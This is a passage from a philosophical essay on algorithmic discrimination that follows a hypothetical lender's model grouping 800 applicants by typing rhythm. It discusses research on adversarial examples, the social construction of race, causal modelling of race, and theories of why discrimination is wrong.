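The nurse may also object that typing has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Hinsch describes a relevance requirement, under which assessors should use only attributes that determine performance, but the legal scholar Sandra Wachter rejects relevance as a test. The objection also depends on people being able to tell which features are relevant, and a well-known experiment with image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that they can.

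Researchers had known for years that changing a photo too slightly for anyone to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. In one example, a network classified an altered photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that such errors occur because networks respond to patterns that really do predict what is in a photo. Many researchers had attributed the errors to noise or to quirks of the networks. Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function f that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. Useful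 features that fail this second test are non-robust, and Ilyas and colleagues think people can't make sense of them.

To test the idea, the researchers took ordinary photos and chose a wrong label for each at random. They altered a photo of a dog, for example, just enough for a trained network to classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A person would see normal photos with nonsensical labels. They then trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection, it was right 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 96.6 percent for normal training.

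In a harder version, the wrong label depended on the true one, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a horse. The visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7 and 64.4 percent, so they must have learned something from the alterations that was also present in ordinary photos.

One critic, Eric Wallace, pointed out that the information could have leaked from the first network, which had learned from correct labels. Buckner reports that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the invisible features could have carried the information. That seems right, so people's failure to see a connection is weak evidence that there isn't one. But it doesn't show that typing predicts defaults, which has to be established from the lender's own records.

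### Real patterns or artefacts?

Buckner asks whether the invisible features are real patterns that human senses miss or artefacts, which are patterns that an instrument creates as it interacts with the world. As an example of a real pattern, many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us can be striking to another bird. An example of an artefact is the apparent drop in pitch of a train's horn as the train passes, since the horn itself doesn't change. Artefacts mislead people who don't know where they come from, but they can be useful for prediction. Weather forecasters use this same Doppler effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

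Buckner suggests telling the two apart with triangulation, a method borrowed from sociology. Researchers use several very different methods to investigate the same question in the data, and a pattern that appears independently in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They extracted visible and invisible features from networks that had learned from labelled images, then tested each kind with three other methods that learn without labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the visible features gave at least 79 percent of the accuracy of the full images with every method. The invisible features gave only 31 percent with the method that suited them least. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts for one way of learning. Their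 evidence counts against the idea that these features are as real as a dog's ears, but it leaves open whether the other methods have invisible features of their own.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once until the small effects add up to a wrong answer. On this account, the new networks learned something from Ilyas's altered photos because the alterations contained jumbled pieces of useful features. Gorton and Lewis found in small artificial networks that more overlap makes a network easier to fool, and that training it to resist attacks reduces the overlap. They could test only the second claim in a real image network,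 and only indirectly.

The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 100 artificial features, 70 of them deliberately faint. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly those 70, which left fewer features to overlap. But Elimadi had made the faint features easy to disrupt, and nobody knows whether features in real photos divide this clearly.

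Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found more than one type of altered image. They reproduced Ilyas's result, then checked whether an image that fooled one network also changed the labels given by four others that differed only in their random starting values. Some images did, which suggests that they used predictive features all the networks had learned. Others exploited a weakness in a single network. When Crawford and colleagues cropped, rotated or recoloured images they had designed to fool only one network, about 86 percent returned to their correct label, while ordinary altered images kept their false label 95 percent of the time.

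A lender could run this check with little effort by training its model several more times from different random starting values and seeing whether it groups the same 800 people each time. If it doesn't, the grouping depends a good deal on chance in the training. If it does, the lender should still try a different type of model before trusting the result, because Li's shortcuts were useful to networks of one type and much less useful to others.

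### What a good prediction is worth

If the grouping passes all these tests and the default rate holds up the following year, the lender can answer the charge that it has no reason to use the grouping. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. This is arbitrary even if the coach does it consistently, because the colour doesn't help the team win. If the runners in red sneakers all came from a club with excellent training, the coach would have some reason to consider sneaker colour, but a better reason to time the runners.

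The strength of the lender's reason depends on the profit and loss on each loan as well as on default rates. By refusing the 800 applicants, the lender avoids 96 defaults and gives up 704 loans that people would have repaid. If a default costs €1,000 and a repaid loan earns €100, it avoids €96,000 in losses and gives up €70,400 in profit. If a repaid loan earns €150, it gives up €105,600, and refusing these applicants is a bad business decision even though the prediction is just as good.

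Neither sum includes the harm the refusals did to the 704. One of them might accept every figure in the lender's records and still object that she lost a flat because of the refusal, or that the lender could have asked for her payslips. The employer who turned down the woman with the Huntington's gene had a much more reliable prediction than the lender has, and her complaint didn't depend on finding a mistake in it.

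## The view that groups of people are made by how people are treated

A prediction about a group can be accurate because of how other people treat its members. In early modern France and Spain, a stranger could have predicted that a Cagot would live in a separate settlement and stay out of certain professions. Popescu-Sarry (2023), in *Discrimination Without Traits*, recounts that their neighbours also forbade Cagots to touch the water in public fountains and made them enter church by a separate door. One doctor who inspected Cagots reported that they had no earlobes. Even if the doctor was right, Cagots were poor and unwelcome because of how their neighbours treated them, and the neighbours could have picked people out by some other sign.

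Social construction is the view that a group exists, or has the features it has, because of how people classify and treat one another. On this view, the lender's critic can also ask who made the 800 a group, in addition to asking what they have in common and whether their default rate will last.

### Causes and constituents

Treatment can make a group in two ways. A group is causally constructed if the way people classify its members gives them their typical features. Cagots were poor partly because other people kept them out of well-paid work. A group is constitutively constructed if membership consists in certain social relations. Nobody can be an outcast unless other people cast her out. If this treatment stopped overnight, the Cagots would no longer be outcasts, but they would still be poor. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*,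 take this distinction from the philosophers Ron Mallon and Sally Haslanger.

Haslanger uses both ideas in her account of gender. On the definition that Mossé and colleagues quote, someone is a woman if she is systematically subordinate in some respect, such as economically or legally, and if certain bodily features mark her out for this treatment. People take these features, real or imagined, as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Men are defined in the same way, but by privilege instead of subordination. Haslanger's account of race has the same form, except that people take the features as evidence of ancestry in some part of the world. On her account of gender, a female whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, so a society without sexism would contain females but no women. Haslanger accepts this result because she means her definitions to help people find and fight injustice,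 not to describe how people ordinarily use the words.

The philosopher Ásta thinks social categories work in a similar way to umpires' calls in baseball. A pitch is a strike because the umpire calls it one. The umpire is trying to track the ball's path and may get it wrong, but the call stands. In the social case, other people confer a status on someone in a particular setting, usually while trying to track some underlying property such as her sex or ancestry. The status consists of what she can and can't do there. A traveller whom the villagers took for a Cagot would have had to use the Cagots' door, whatever his ancestry.

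### Constructed groups can be real

If people's behaviour makes a group, a change in their behaviour can change the group. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people often react to how they are classified, whereas quarks don't. His best-known example is multiple personality. Psychiatrists saw very few cases before the 1970s. After some sensational cases, more and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms their doctors expected, and then the symptoms changed. The first patients had two or three personalities each, and within a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17. Psychiatrists had to keep revising their description to fit the patients it had helped to produce. Hacking called this a looping effect, and it suggests that records about people may go out of date faster than records about minerals.

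Mallon argued that classification can also keep a group stable. When everyone knows that a social role exists, and knows that everyone else knows it, each person has a reason to act accordingly. A baker with nothing against Cagots might still have refused to hire one for fear of losing customers. The role then works like one of Richard Boyd's mechanisms. It keeps poverty, separate housing and certain occupations together, so anyone who knows one of these facts about a person can predict the others. *Race as a Regulatory Kind* (Brewer 2025) attributes much of the stability of racial categories to institutions. Census forms, immigration law and forensic databases all use these categories, so officials keep sorting people the same way.

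Khalidi denies that looping makes a kind unreal, and argues that looping isn't limited to people. Breeders had an idea of a greyhound and bred dogs to fit it, and the breed is now a good guide to how fast a dog can run. He also distinguishes social kinds by how much they depend on what people think. A country can have a recession before anyone has the concept of one. Money requires people to have some idea of money, but a particular banknote can be money without anyone thinking of it as money, such as one that slips behind a cupboard at the printer's. Permanent residency depends on attitudes the most, because officials have to recognise each person as a permanent resident.

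Calling a group constructed therefore doesn't settle whether it is arbitrary. The Cagots were a real group for the purpose of prediction, and a merchant who refused them credit because they were poor would have had a commercial reason. But it is hard to see how anyone could have justified the treatment to a Cagot. Of the three complaints that people express with the word "arbitrary", only the one about justification would have been valid.

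### What "correlated with race" takes for granted

Computer scientists often say that a feature such as postcode is correlated with race. A correlation holds between two things, so this implies that a person's race and postcode are separate facts about her. That is the right way to talk about height and weight, which can be measured separately. But it would be odd to say that being a bachelor is correlated with being unmarried, because being unmarried is part of being a bachelor.

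Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that race and sex are more like being a bachelor than most researchers assume. Their first example is religion. A researcher might draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe that the Pope is infallible. But these practices and beliefs help make Catholicism the religion it is. Although a person can be Catholic without doing either, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion if all Catholics gave up the Pope and went to synagogue on Saturdays.

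The standard method for drawing such diagrams requires modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test it on a well-known case from the 1970s, in which the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 percent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. A causal analyst would treat choice of department as an effect of sex, hold it fixed, and look for any remaining direct effect of sex.

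Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that who applies to which department is part of what sex means in our society. As they put it, "math is a male-y thing". In a world where as many women as men applied to study mathematics, being a woman would be a different social position. They don't see why we should use that world's admission rates to judge whether Berkeley discriminated in this one.

They make the same objection to asking what effect race would have if Black and white Americans had equally prosperous families and neighbourhoods. American lenders and landlords treated Black families as Black partly by keeping them out of some neighbourhoods and confining them to others. Paul Taylor, a philosopher whom Mossé and colleagues discuss, holds that a person's race consists of appearance, ancestry and a social position that includes typical conditions of housing, employment and insurance. If he is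 right, a postcode can represent part of a person's race as well as give information about it.

Judges have sometimes used supposed proxies for race to decide what race someone was. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India. Federal law then restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white, and in 1923 the Court ruled that he wasn't. The judges used caste, ancestry and birthplace to help decide Thind's race, and a programmer today might delete those same facts from a data set as proxies for race.

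### When is a decision based on race?

Suppose a bank refuses applicants from a poor and mostly Black neighbourhood without knowing anyone's race. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks when a decision based on a factor that correlates with race is a decision based on race. On her "thick constructivist" view, to have a race is to occupy a social position because of certain physical traits, and a set of statistical regularities shows what that position is. These might include where people live, how much they earn and how often the police stop them. On this view, someone who acts on the correlations that make up the position is acting on race, even if her data doesn't include it.

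A borrower's legal position could depend on whether a feature the lender uses is distinct from race or a constituent of it. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, explains that American law presumes a decision-maker may use a distinct feature, and requires at most a fairly modest justification for any resulting racial disparity. Using a constituent of race counts as treating people differently by race, which is much harder to justify. The difference matters more in credit now that the federal regulator says lenders aren't liable for disparities alone.

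One worry is that the answer covers too much. Income, education and credit history all differ between Black and white Americans, so on this view a bank that checked applicants' payslips might be deciding by race. Hu accepts that her view has considerable consequences. She and Kohler-Hausmann also say that not every decision that acts on a social category is wrongful. That makes the conclusion less startling, but the bank still needs a separate theory of which decisions are wrongful.

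Another worry is that people could change their race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that where someone lives is only one of many things that make up their race, and it needn't be enough on its own to change it. A white person who moves to a mostly Black neighbourhood stays white, though the move may have a racial meaning.

Defenders of statistical tests can still define a proxy as a feature that predicts an outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed this definition, and Hellman illustrates it with a life insurer that is legally barred from using genetic information. Using its model, the insurer finds that members of a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease make more claims. If members and non-members with the same genes are equally likely to claim, membership predicts claims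 only because it correlates with those genes, so it is a proxy for them.

The test works well here because joining a Facebook group is not part of having a gene, so the insurer can hold one fixed and vary the other. This may not be possible with race. A researcher who compares Black and white borrowers with the same neighbourhood, schooling and income may find no difference in how the bank treats them. On a thick constructivist view, this would not show that the bank ignores race, because holding those things fixed removes much of what race is.

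### A causal reply

Social scientists have good evidence that race affects hiring, and a theory of race that ruled out such evidence would be strange. In a famous 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But if having a name such as Jamal is part of what it is to be Black, then name and race can't be separate causes in one modular causal diagram, and it is unclear what the experiment measured. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) find the same difficulty in asking whether a bank would have lent to a woman called Nora if she weren't Latina, because someone has to decide what else about her would be different.

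Researchers could try to avoid the problem by studying how employers perceive race without saying what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object with an example about witches. A woman in a pointed hat moves her lips and waves a stick. People who think she is a witch see her casting a spell, while others see her talking to herself. A researcher can't change whether people see a witch without also changing what they see her doing. Psychologists have found something similar with race. In one study the paper cites, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the man pushing was Black. In another, they were more likely to classify someone as white if he wore high-status clothes.

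Mossé and colleagues have a better reply, which uses the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and so pecks at a crimson card. "Red" and "crimson" can't be separate causes in one diagram either, because nobody can turn the card blue and keep it crimson. But nobody concludes from this that redness has no effect on the bird. We can describe the bird's behaviour in one model that lists shades and in another that lists only colours. A rule connects the two models by counting crimson and scarlet as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue. The simpler model is accurate if changing any red shade to any blue one has the effect on pecking that the model gives for changing red to blue. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency.

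They propose to treat race as the colour and its constituents as the shades. Names, schooling, neighbourhood and appearance go into the detailed model, and race into the simple one. Modularity then has to hold only within each model. An experimenter who changes Greg to Jamal changes race by changing one of the things that make it up. If the models are consistent, the effect of race on callbacks is

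P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of merely observing it.

Experiments can largely settle whether the models are consistent. Suppose that changing Greg to Jamal on a résumé lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 8. Researchers would then have no single effect of race to report and would have to decide how to combine the two results.

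This reply refutes the claim that constituents can't have a place in causal models. It doesn't solve Hu's puzzle, because the rule that connects the two models has to state which features make up race, and the puzzle was whether neighbourhood is one of them. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is partly a moral one. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man, and the justices disagreed about what else should change when they imagined him as a woman. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

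Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reach a similar conclusion from the opposing side. They allow that a researcher can test for discrimination, but think she needs theories of what race is and what fair treatment is before she can decide what to hold fixed. Both sides therefore agree that a bank can't determine from loan data alone, however much it has, whether it is deciding by race.

### A learned grouping as a remedy

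If racial groups are made by how people are treated, those who want to reduce inequality face a dilemma, which Benthall and Haynes describe in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2019). A system that ignores race will learn the inequality already in its data, but using racial labels to correct that inequality keeps sorting people into categories that societies created to rank them.

Benthall and Haynes propose that a program look for segregation without using racial labels. Each person has a list of yes-or-no facts about appearance, class and national origin. The program adds up the lists for each neighbourhood and finds the combination of features on which neighbourhoods differ most, known as the first principal component. Suppose 80 percent of people in the north of a town have light skin and 70 percent are well off, compared with 30 and 20 percent in the south, while the share with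 foreign-born parents is the same in both. The combination would include skin colour and wealth but leave out parentage. The program scores everyone on this combination and uses a cutoff to divide them into groups. Engineers could use these groups in place of official races when adjusting a lending model to treat groups more equally. A similar method looks for people who rarely have friends in common.

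Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the system, so nobody knows what groups it would find. If the groups didn't match any familiar race, the method might have failed, or it might have found a group that others keep apart but nobody has named. Benthall and Haynes would count such a discovery as a benefit of the technique.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree with much of this account of the problem but not with the proposed solution. They argue that employers and police officers will keep sorting people by race whatever categories an engineer uses, so a system that stops measuring race could miss what they do. Groups that describe segregated housing may also be of little use for studying courts or schools. Finally, Hanna and colleagues expect people to interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic ancestry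 tests already do with their results. The first objection is a good reason not to replace racial statistics with learned groups, but a weaker reason not to use both.

The proposal is awkward for anyone who thinks a learned grouping is objectionable in itself. The program would put people into nameless groups without their knowledge, much as the lender's model does. But Benthall and Haynes want to use the groups to find people who already suffer from separation and treat them better, while the lender wants to know whom to refuse.

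### Does anyone treat the 800 as a group?

The lender could check whether other people already keep the 800 apart from the other 9,200 applicants. Sociologists often measure segregation with a dissimilarity index. For each neighbourhood, they take the difference between the share of one group that lives there and the share of the other group that does, ignoring the sign. They then add up the differences and halve the total. If 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other live in the north of a town, and the rest live in the south, the difference is 0.7 in each area, so the index is 0.7. If both groups of applicants are split evenly between north and south, the index is 0. The lender could make similar comparisons for schools and jobs.

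If it finds no differences, the 800 are like people with attached earlobes in most societies today, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of people who share a trait with no social meaning. An admissions officer might turn down applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That could be irrational or unkind, and it could breach her duty to judge applicants on academic grounds, but it wouldn't be like turning down women, because nobody else treats people differently for their earlobes. Popescu-Sarry's example of the Cagots shows that a trait's lack of social meaning can be temporary.

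The 800 could also belong to a constructed group that nobody has noticed. Like a recession, such a group can exist before anyone has a concept of it. If most of the 800 turn out to be night workers with unsteady pay, the critic could say that the lender's refusals add to a disadvantage that employers created.

The racial make-up of the 800 could also be even only because two correlations cancel out. Suppose Black applicants more often apply at night, white applicants more often dim their screens, and the model's formula balances the two habits exactly. Time of day is then correlated with race even though membership in the 800 is not. If night work is part of the social position of Black people in that country, a thick constructivist could argue that the lender has partly decided by race. Checking only who ends up in the group would miss this.

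Once the lender starts refusing people, it confers a status on them in Ásta's sense. Everyone the model flags has this status, including an applicant whose phone recorded the wrong time, just as a pitch called a strike counts as one even if the umpire misjudged it. The status matters little when it affects only one product from one company, because an applicant can try elsewhere. It would matter much more if every bank used the same model, and landlords and employers bought the scores. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that companies that define racial proxies can create new classes of people in this way, with different access to resources and different standing.

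Hacking's loop could begin even if the 800 never learned about the model. He thought a classification could affect people who didn't know about it, because institutions and families also act on it. Refused applicants might turn to costlier lenders and fall behind, and later records would then make the grouping look more accurate than it was. If people did learn about the model, they might turn up their screens, and the pattern would stop predicting anything.

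In either case, the lender can't defend itself by saying it merely found the group. Its refusals would have helped make the 800 what they are, and it would have to justify that to them as well as its calculations. This argument is of little help to the first woman the lender refuses, because no one else has yet treated her kind of typing as a mark of anything. She can still make her other complaints, but whether she can also complain of discrimination depends on whether the word applies to a group that has no social significance yet.

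## The view that the wrong depends on a group's standing in society

In the broadest sense, to discriminate is to tell things apart, which every model does. Many philosophers think discrimination becomes objectionable because of the social position of the people it burdens. A lender that turns down women adds to disadvantages they already face in other parts of life, which is not true, at least so far, of a lender that turns down people who dim their phone screens.

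### Socially salient groups

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) reserves the term "group discrimination" for treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people treat one another across many social settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* lists employment, university admissions, policing and immigration among the settings in which race, sex and religion have long mattered. Eye colour and attached earlobes matter in hardly any of these settings.

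In earlier work, Lippert-Rasmussen argued that this should make a moral difference because an act of discrimination belongs to a widespread pattern of similar acts, and the pattern makes it harmful or disrespectful. Tenants turned away by one landlord because of their religion can rent from another, but if most landlords in the town turn them away, each refusal makes it harder for them to find a home at all. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore considered discrimination, defined this way, a good but fallible sign of wrongdoing.

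When the lender refuses its first applicant from the 800, there is no such pattern, so the refusal isn't group discrimination. It could still be wrong for another reason, and Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think any single theory explains every wrongful case. In his 2025 book he considers three theories, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He thinks each can explain some standard cases, such as an employer who rejects women, but that all three explain discrimination by algorithms less well.

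The theories differ over a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, but nobody ever learns his motive and she soon finds a better-paid job. Many people think he wronged her anyway, which suggests that harm doesn't fully explain the wrong. The lender, by contrast, has nothing against people who type in short bursts, but it may do a good deal of harm to the 704 who would have repaid.

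### Demeaning treatment and subordination

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it expresses, given the society's history and conventions, and on whether the person responsible has power over them. Firing a woman for her sex is demeaning because employers have long treated women as inferior, but firing her for the number of syllables in her surname is not, because there is no such history.

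On this view, the lender's refusals could be demeaning even though it meant no insult and the 800 don't know about the grouping. The lender also has power over people who need loans. But people have no history of being mistreated for their typing rhythm, so refusing them loans on that basis doesn't express anything about their worth.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters in itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tourist who doesn't know the local language well accidentally uses a slur. If nobody is hurt and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to say what was wrong with using the word. If someone is hurt, the harm seems to explain the wrong. If that is right, the lack of a demeaning message isn't much of a defence for the lender, because its refusals may still harm people.

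Sophia Moreau, a philosopher of law, argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, and that one of the ways it does this is by keeping a group subordinate. Members of a subordinate group have less power than others, people take their complaints less seriously, and stereotypes portray them as having bad qualities. Ordinary arrangements also make their low position look normal. None of this is true of the 800; for example, no one ignores their complaints because of how they type.

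Another way is to deny people what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without constantly having to treat one of their traits as a disadvantage. Someone who has to think about her religion whenever she applies for a job or looks for a flat lacks this freedom. The 800 can't worry about a grouping they don't know exists. If the criteria leaked, they might start thinking about their screens before every application, but that is a much smaller burden than hiding a religion.

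Moreau's remaining ground for complaint is the most promising one for the 800. She thinks it can be wrong to deny someone a basic good, meaning one she needs to be, and to be seen as, a full and equal participant in society. A loan for the deposit on a flat might be a basic good, unlike a loan for a larger television. One of the 704 who can't rent a home without a deposit loan could therefore complain on this ground, whatever group she belongs to. Critics reply that failing to be a full and equal participant is the same as being subordinate, so this is not a separate wrong. The reply seems hasty, since someone who belongs to no group that others look down on can still be unable to rent a home.

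### Lasting and substantial disadvantage

Tarunabh Khaitan's theory is about the purpose of discrimination law, not what makes an individual act wrong. He thinks the law exists to narrow the gaps in advantage between social groups, so that their members have more freedom and live better. The gaps that concern him are "abiding, pervasive, and substantial", meaning that they last, extend across many areas of life, and are large.

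Khaitan's theory would give the 800 a claim to protection only if people like them were worse off than others in many respects and for a long time. A refusal may be a serious setback for one of the 800, but one lender's policy affects only one area of life, and its effect may not last if the pattern depends on one failing delivery company.

Foran (2022) argues in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* that a ground doesn't always need a disadvantaged group. He proposes that the law should protect a personal characteristic if it is generally morally irrelevant and if people commonly hold attitudes about it that treat some as inferior. This fits the law in many countries, where men can also sue for sex discrimination. His proposal doesn't help the 800, because there are no common attitudes about people who apply for loans late at night from a dim phone.

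### Does discrimination require a salient group?

Eidelson rejects the requirement of social salience. In his 2015 book, as quoted by Foran, he defines discriminating against a person as treating her less favourably than one treats or would treat another "on the basis of property P", where P can be any property. A lender that refuses people because their typing puts them above a cutoff therefore discriminates against them, but this leaves open whether the refusal is wrong.

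He keeps the questions apart because a narrower definition can hide a moral argument. Suppose someone says that refusing the 800 can't be discrimination because the group isn't salient, and then concludes that the refusal needs no special justification. They have relied on the definition without explaining why salience matters.

Frej Klem Thomsen makes a related argument in *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011). He thinks few people would be surprised if he complained of discrimination after being fired because his first name began with "F". He doubts that there is a principled way to limit the wrong to certain groups. Limiting it to traits people can't change wouldQexclude religion and marital status, which are on the usual lists. All else being equal, he sees no reason why firing someone for having a three-syllable name should be less serious than firing her for being Black.

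Everything else is seldom equal, since someone who lost her job because of her name could probably find another employer who didn't care about it. Thomsen allows for this in a later paper, *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*. He argues that indirect discrimination by algorithms is bad because of the harm it causes, and that the harm depends partly on how vulnerable a person and her group already are. On this view, social standing affects how serious the wrong is, but a person can have a complaint without belonging to a recognised group.

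Discrimination is not the same as using an irrelevant criterion. An employer who hires only relatives, or picks between applicants by tossing a coin, uses a criterion that has nothing to do with the job, but most people would call the first nepotism and the second a lottery. A restaurant owner with racist customers may find that race is relevant to profit, but hiring only white waiters would still be discrimination. So the lender can't show that it isn't discriminating just by showing that its criterion predicts default.

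### Can a score treat someone as an individual?

Some philosophers have thought that discrimination is disrespectful when it rests on a false belief that some people have lower moral worth. Software has no beliefs about anyone's worth, so an automated refusal would not be disrespectful in this sense. Eidelson's account is more likely to apply to such a refusal, because it concerns how people make decisions. To respect someone as an equal, a decision-maker has to find out that person's interests and give them the same weight as other people's, unless there is a good reason not to. A manager who believes that men and women are equals can still fail to do this.

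The lender's managers should weigh everyone's interests when they decide how to use a score, which doesn't do this itself. At a cost of €1,000 per default and a profit of €100 per repaid loan, as before, refusing all 800 leaves the lender €25,600 better off. That is about €36 for each of the 704 who would have repaid. If losing the loan harms them by more than this on average, the refusals harm them more than they benefit the lender (leaving aside the 96 who would default, whom a refusal might help or hurt). Managers who never ask how much a refusal harms an applicant give her interests no weight. Moreau argues that this kind of negligence can make indirect discrimination disrespectful even when nobody intends it.

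The lender could reply that a business is entitled to favour its own interests to some extent. It could also reply that its managers may think just as little about the other 9,200 applicants. If so, the 800 would have grounds to complain that the lender is callous, but not that it counts their interests for less than other people's.

Eidelson also asks whether a decision-maker treated someone as an individual, which he regards as a matter of respecting her autonomy. The decision-maker can still use statistics, but in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) Eidelson requires him to give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has shaped her own life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably easy to get. The decision-maker also must not judge her in a way that belittles her ability to make her own choices.

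An automated score can meet this standard by using an applicant's savings and her record of paying rent on time, which reflect choices she made that bear on whether she will repay. A score based only on typing rhythm, time of day and phone settings fails if the lender could easily have asked for those records. A human loan officer who judged applicants by their shoes would fail in the same way. The lender doesn't have to interview all 10,000 people, because evidence that is very expensive to collect isn't reasonably available.

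The lender's explanation to the applicant also matters. The lender can say that it won't lend at a 12 percent default rate. If it says that people like her don't repay, it treats repayment as determined by her type rather than by her. Either way, her complaint doesn't depend on her group's standing, and she could make it even if she were the only person the model had flagged.

### Making an earlier wrong worse

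Hellman has another theory, about where a person's disadvantage came from. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) finds the idea in a 1969 decision by an American appeals court, which prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The system seemed neutral because it rewarded experience, but the company had earlier denied Black workers the chance to gain it.

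In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) says that someone compounds an injustice when they take the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and by doing so make the victim's situation worse. She gives the example of Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Amy is more likely to die in the coming year than a woman who hasn't suffered abuse, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. The insurer didn't abuse Amy, but it compounds the injustice by using the abuse as a reason to charge her more. Hellman thinks compounding an injustice always counts against an action, though other reasons may outweigh it. She thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary rate, and that a law may be necessary so that insurers who do this don't lose customers to those who don't.

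More accurate data won't solve this problem, because the insurer's data about Amy are already correct. Using different data may not solve it either. Hellman imagines a man called Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him for being Black. A lender knows that using income will exclude many people like him, so it uses a model to find other predictors, which turn out to be credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged Darnell's credit and health, and low pay may have made him less likely to marry, so the lender would still be penalizing him for the effects of discrimination.

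Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks such examples are persuasive for other reasons. One is that it is bad to further burden people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, whether because of a crime or an illness. Another is that an insurer that uses domestic abuse to set prices may seem to accept the abuse as an ordinary fact of business. He doubts that any objection remains apart from these concerns.

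Eidelson changes one of Hellman's cases. In his version, a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early, and a prisoner scores as violent because he suffered abuse as a child. The state isn't interested in the abuse, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man only what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Hellman suggested in a published reply that their intuitions may simply differ. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, is closer to Eidelson. He thinks a different duty explains the examples better, which is to avoid doing further harm to anyone whom injustice has already left worse off than others. A duty to stay out of other people's injustice may also play a part.

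Eidelson focuses instead on how a decision will affect the pattern of inequality in a society. When skills or wealth correlate with a visible trait such as race, employers use the trait to guess who has the skills. People who expect rejection then have less reason to train, so the guess comes true. A perfectly accurate algorithm would help to sustain this cycle, because people with worse opportunities do have worse results on average. Eidelson's objection would hold even if the inequality arose innocently. But it would no longer hold if easier lending led many Black borrowers into foreclosure and left them worse off than before. It doesn't apply to the 800 at all, because nobody can see who they are, and refusing them doesn't widen any gap between groups that people recognise.

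### A past wrong that no list names

Hellman's theory requires a victim of injustice, but the victim doesn't have to belong to a recognised group. Her examples include victims of domestic abuse and pupils of badly funded schools, and neither group is on the EU's list of protected grounds. So the theory might apply to some of the 800.

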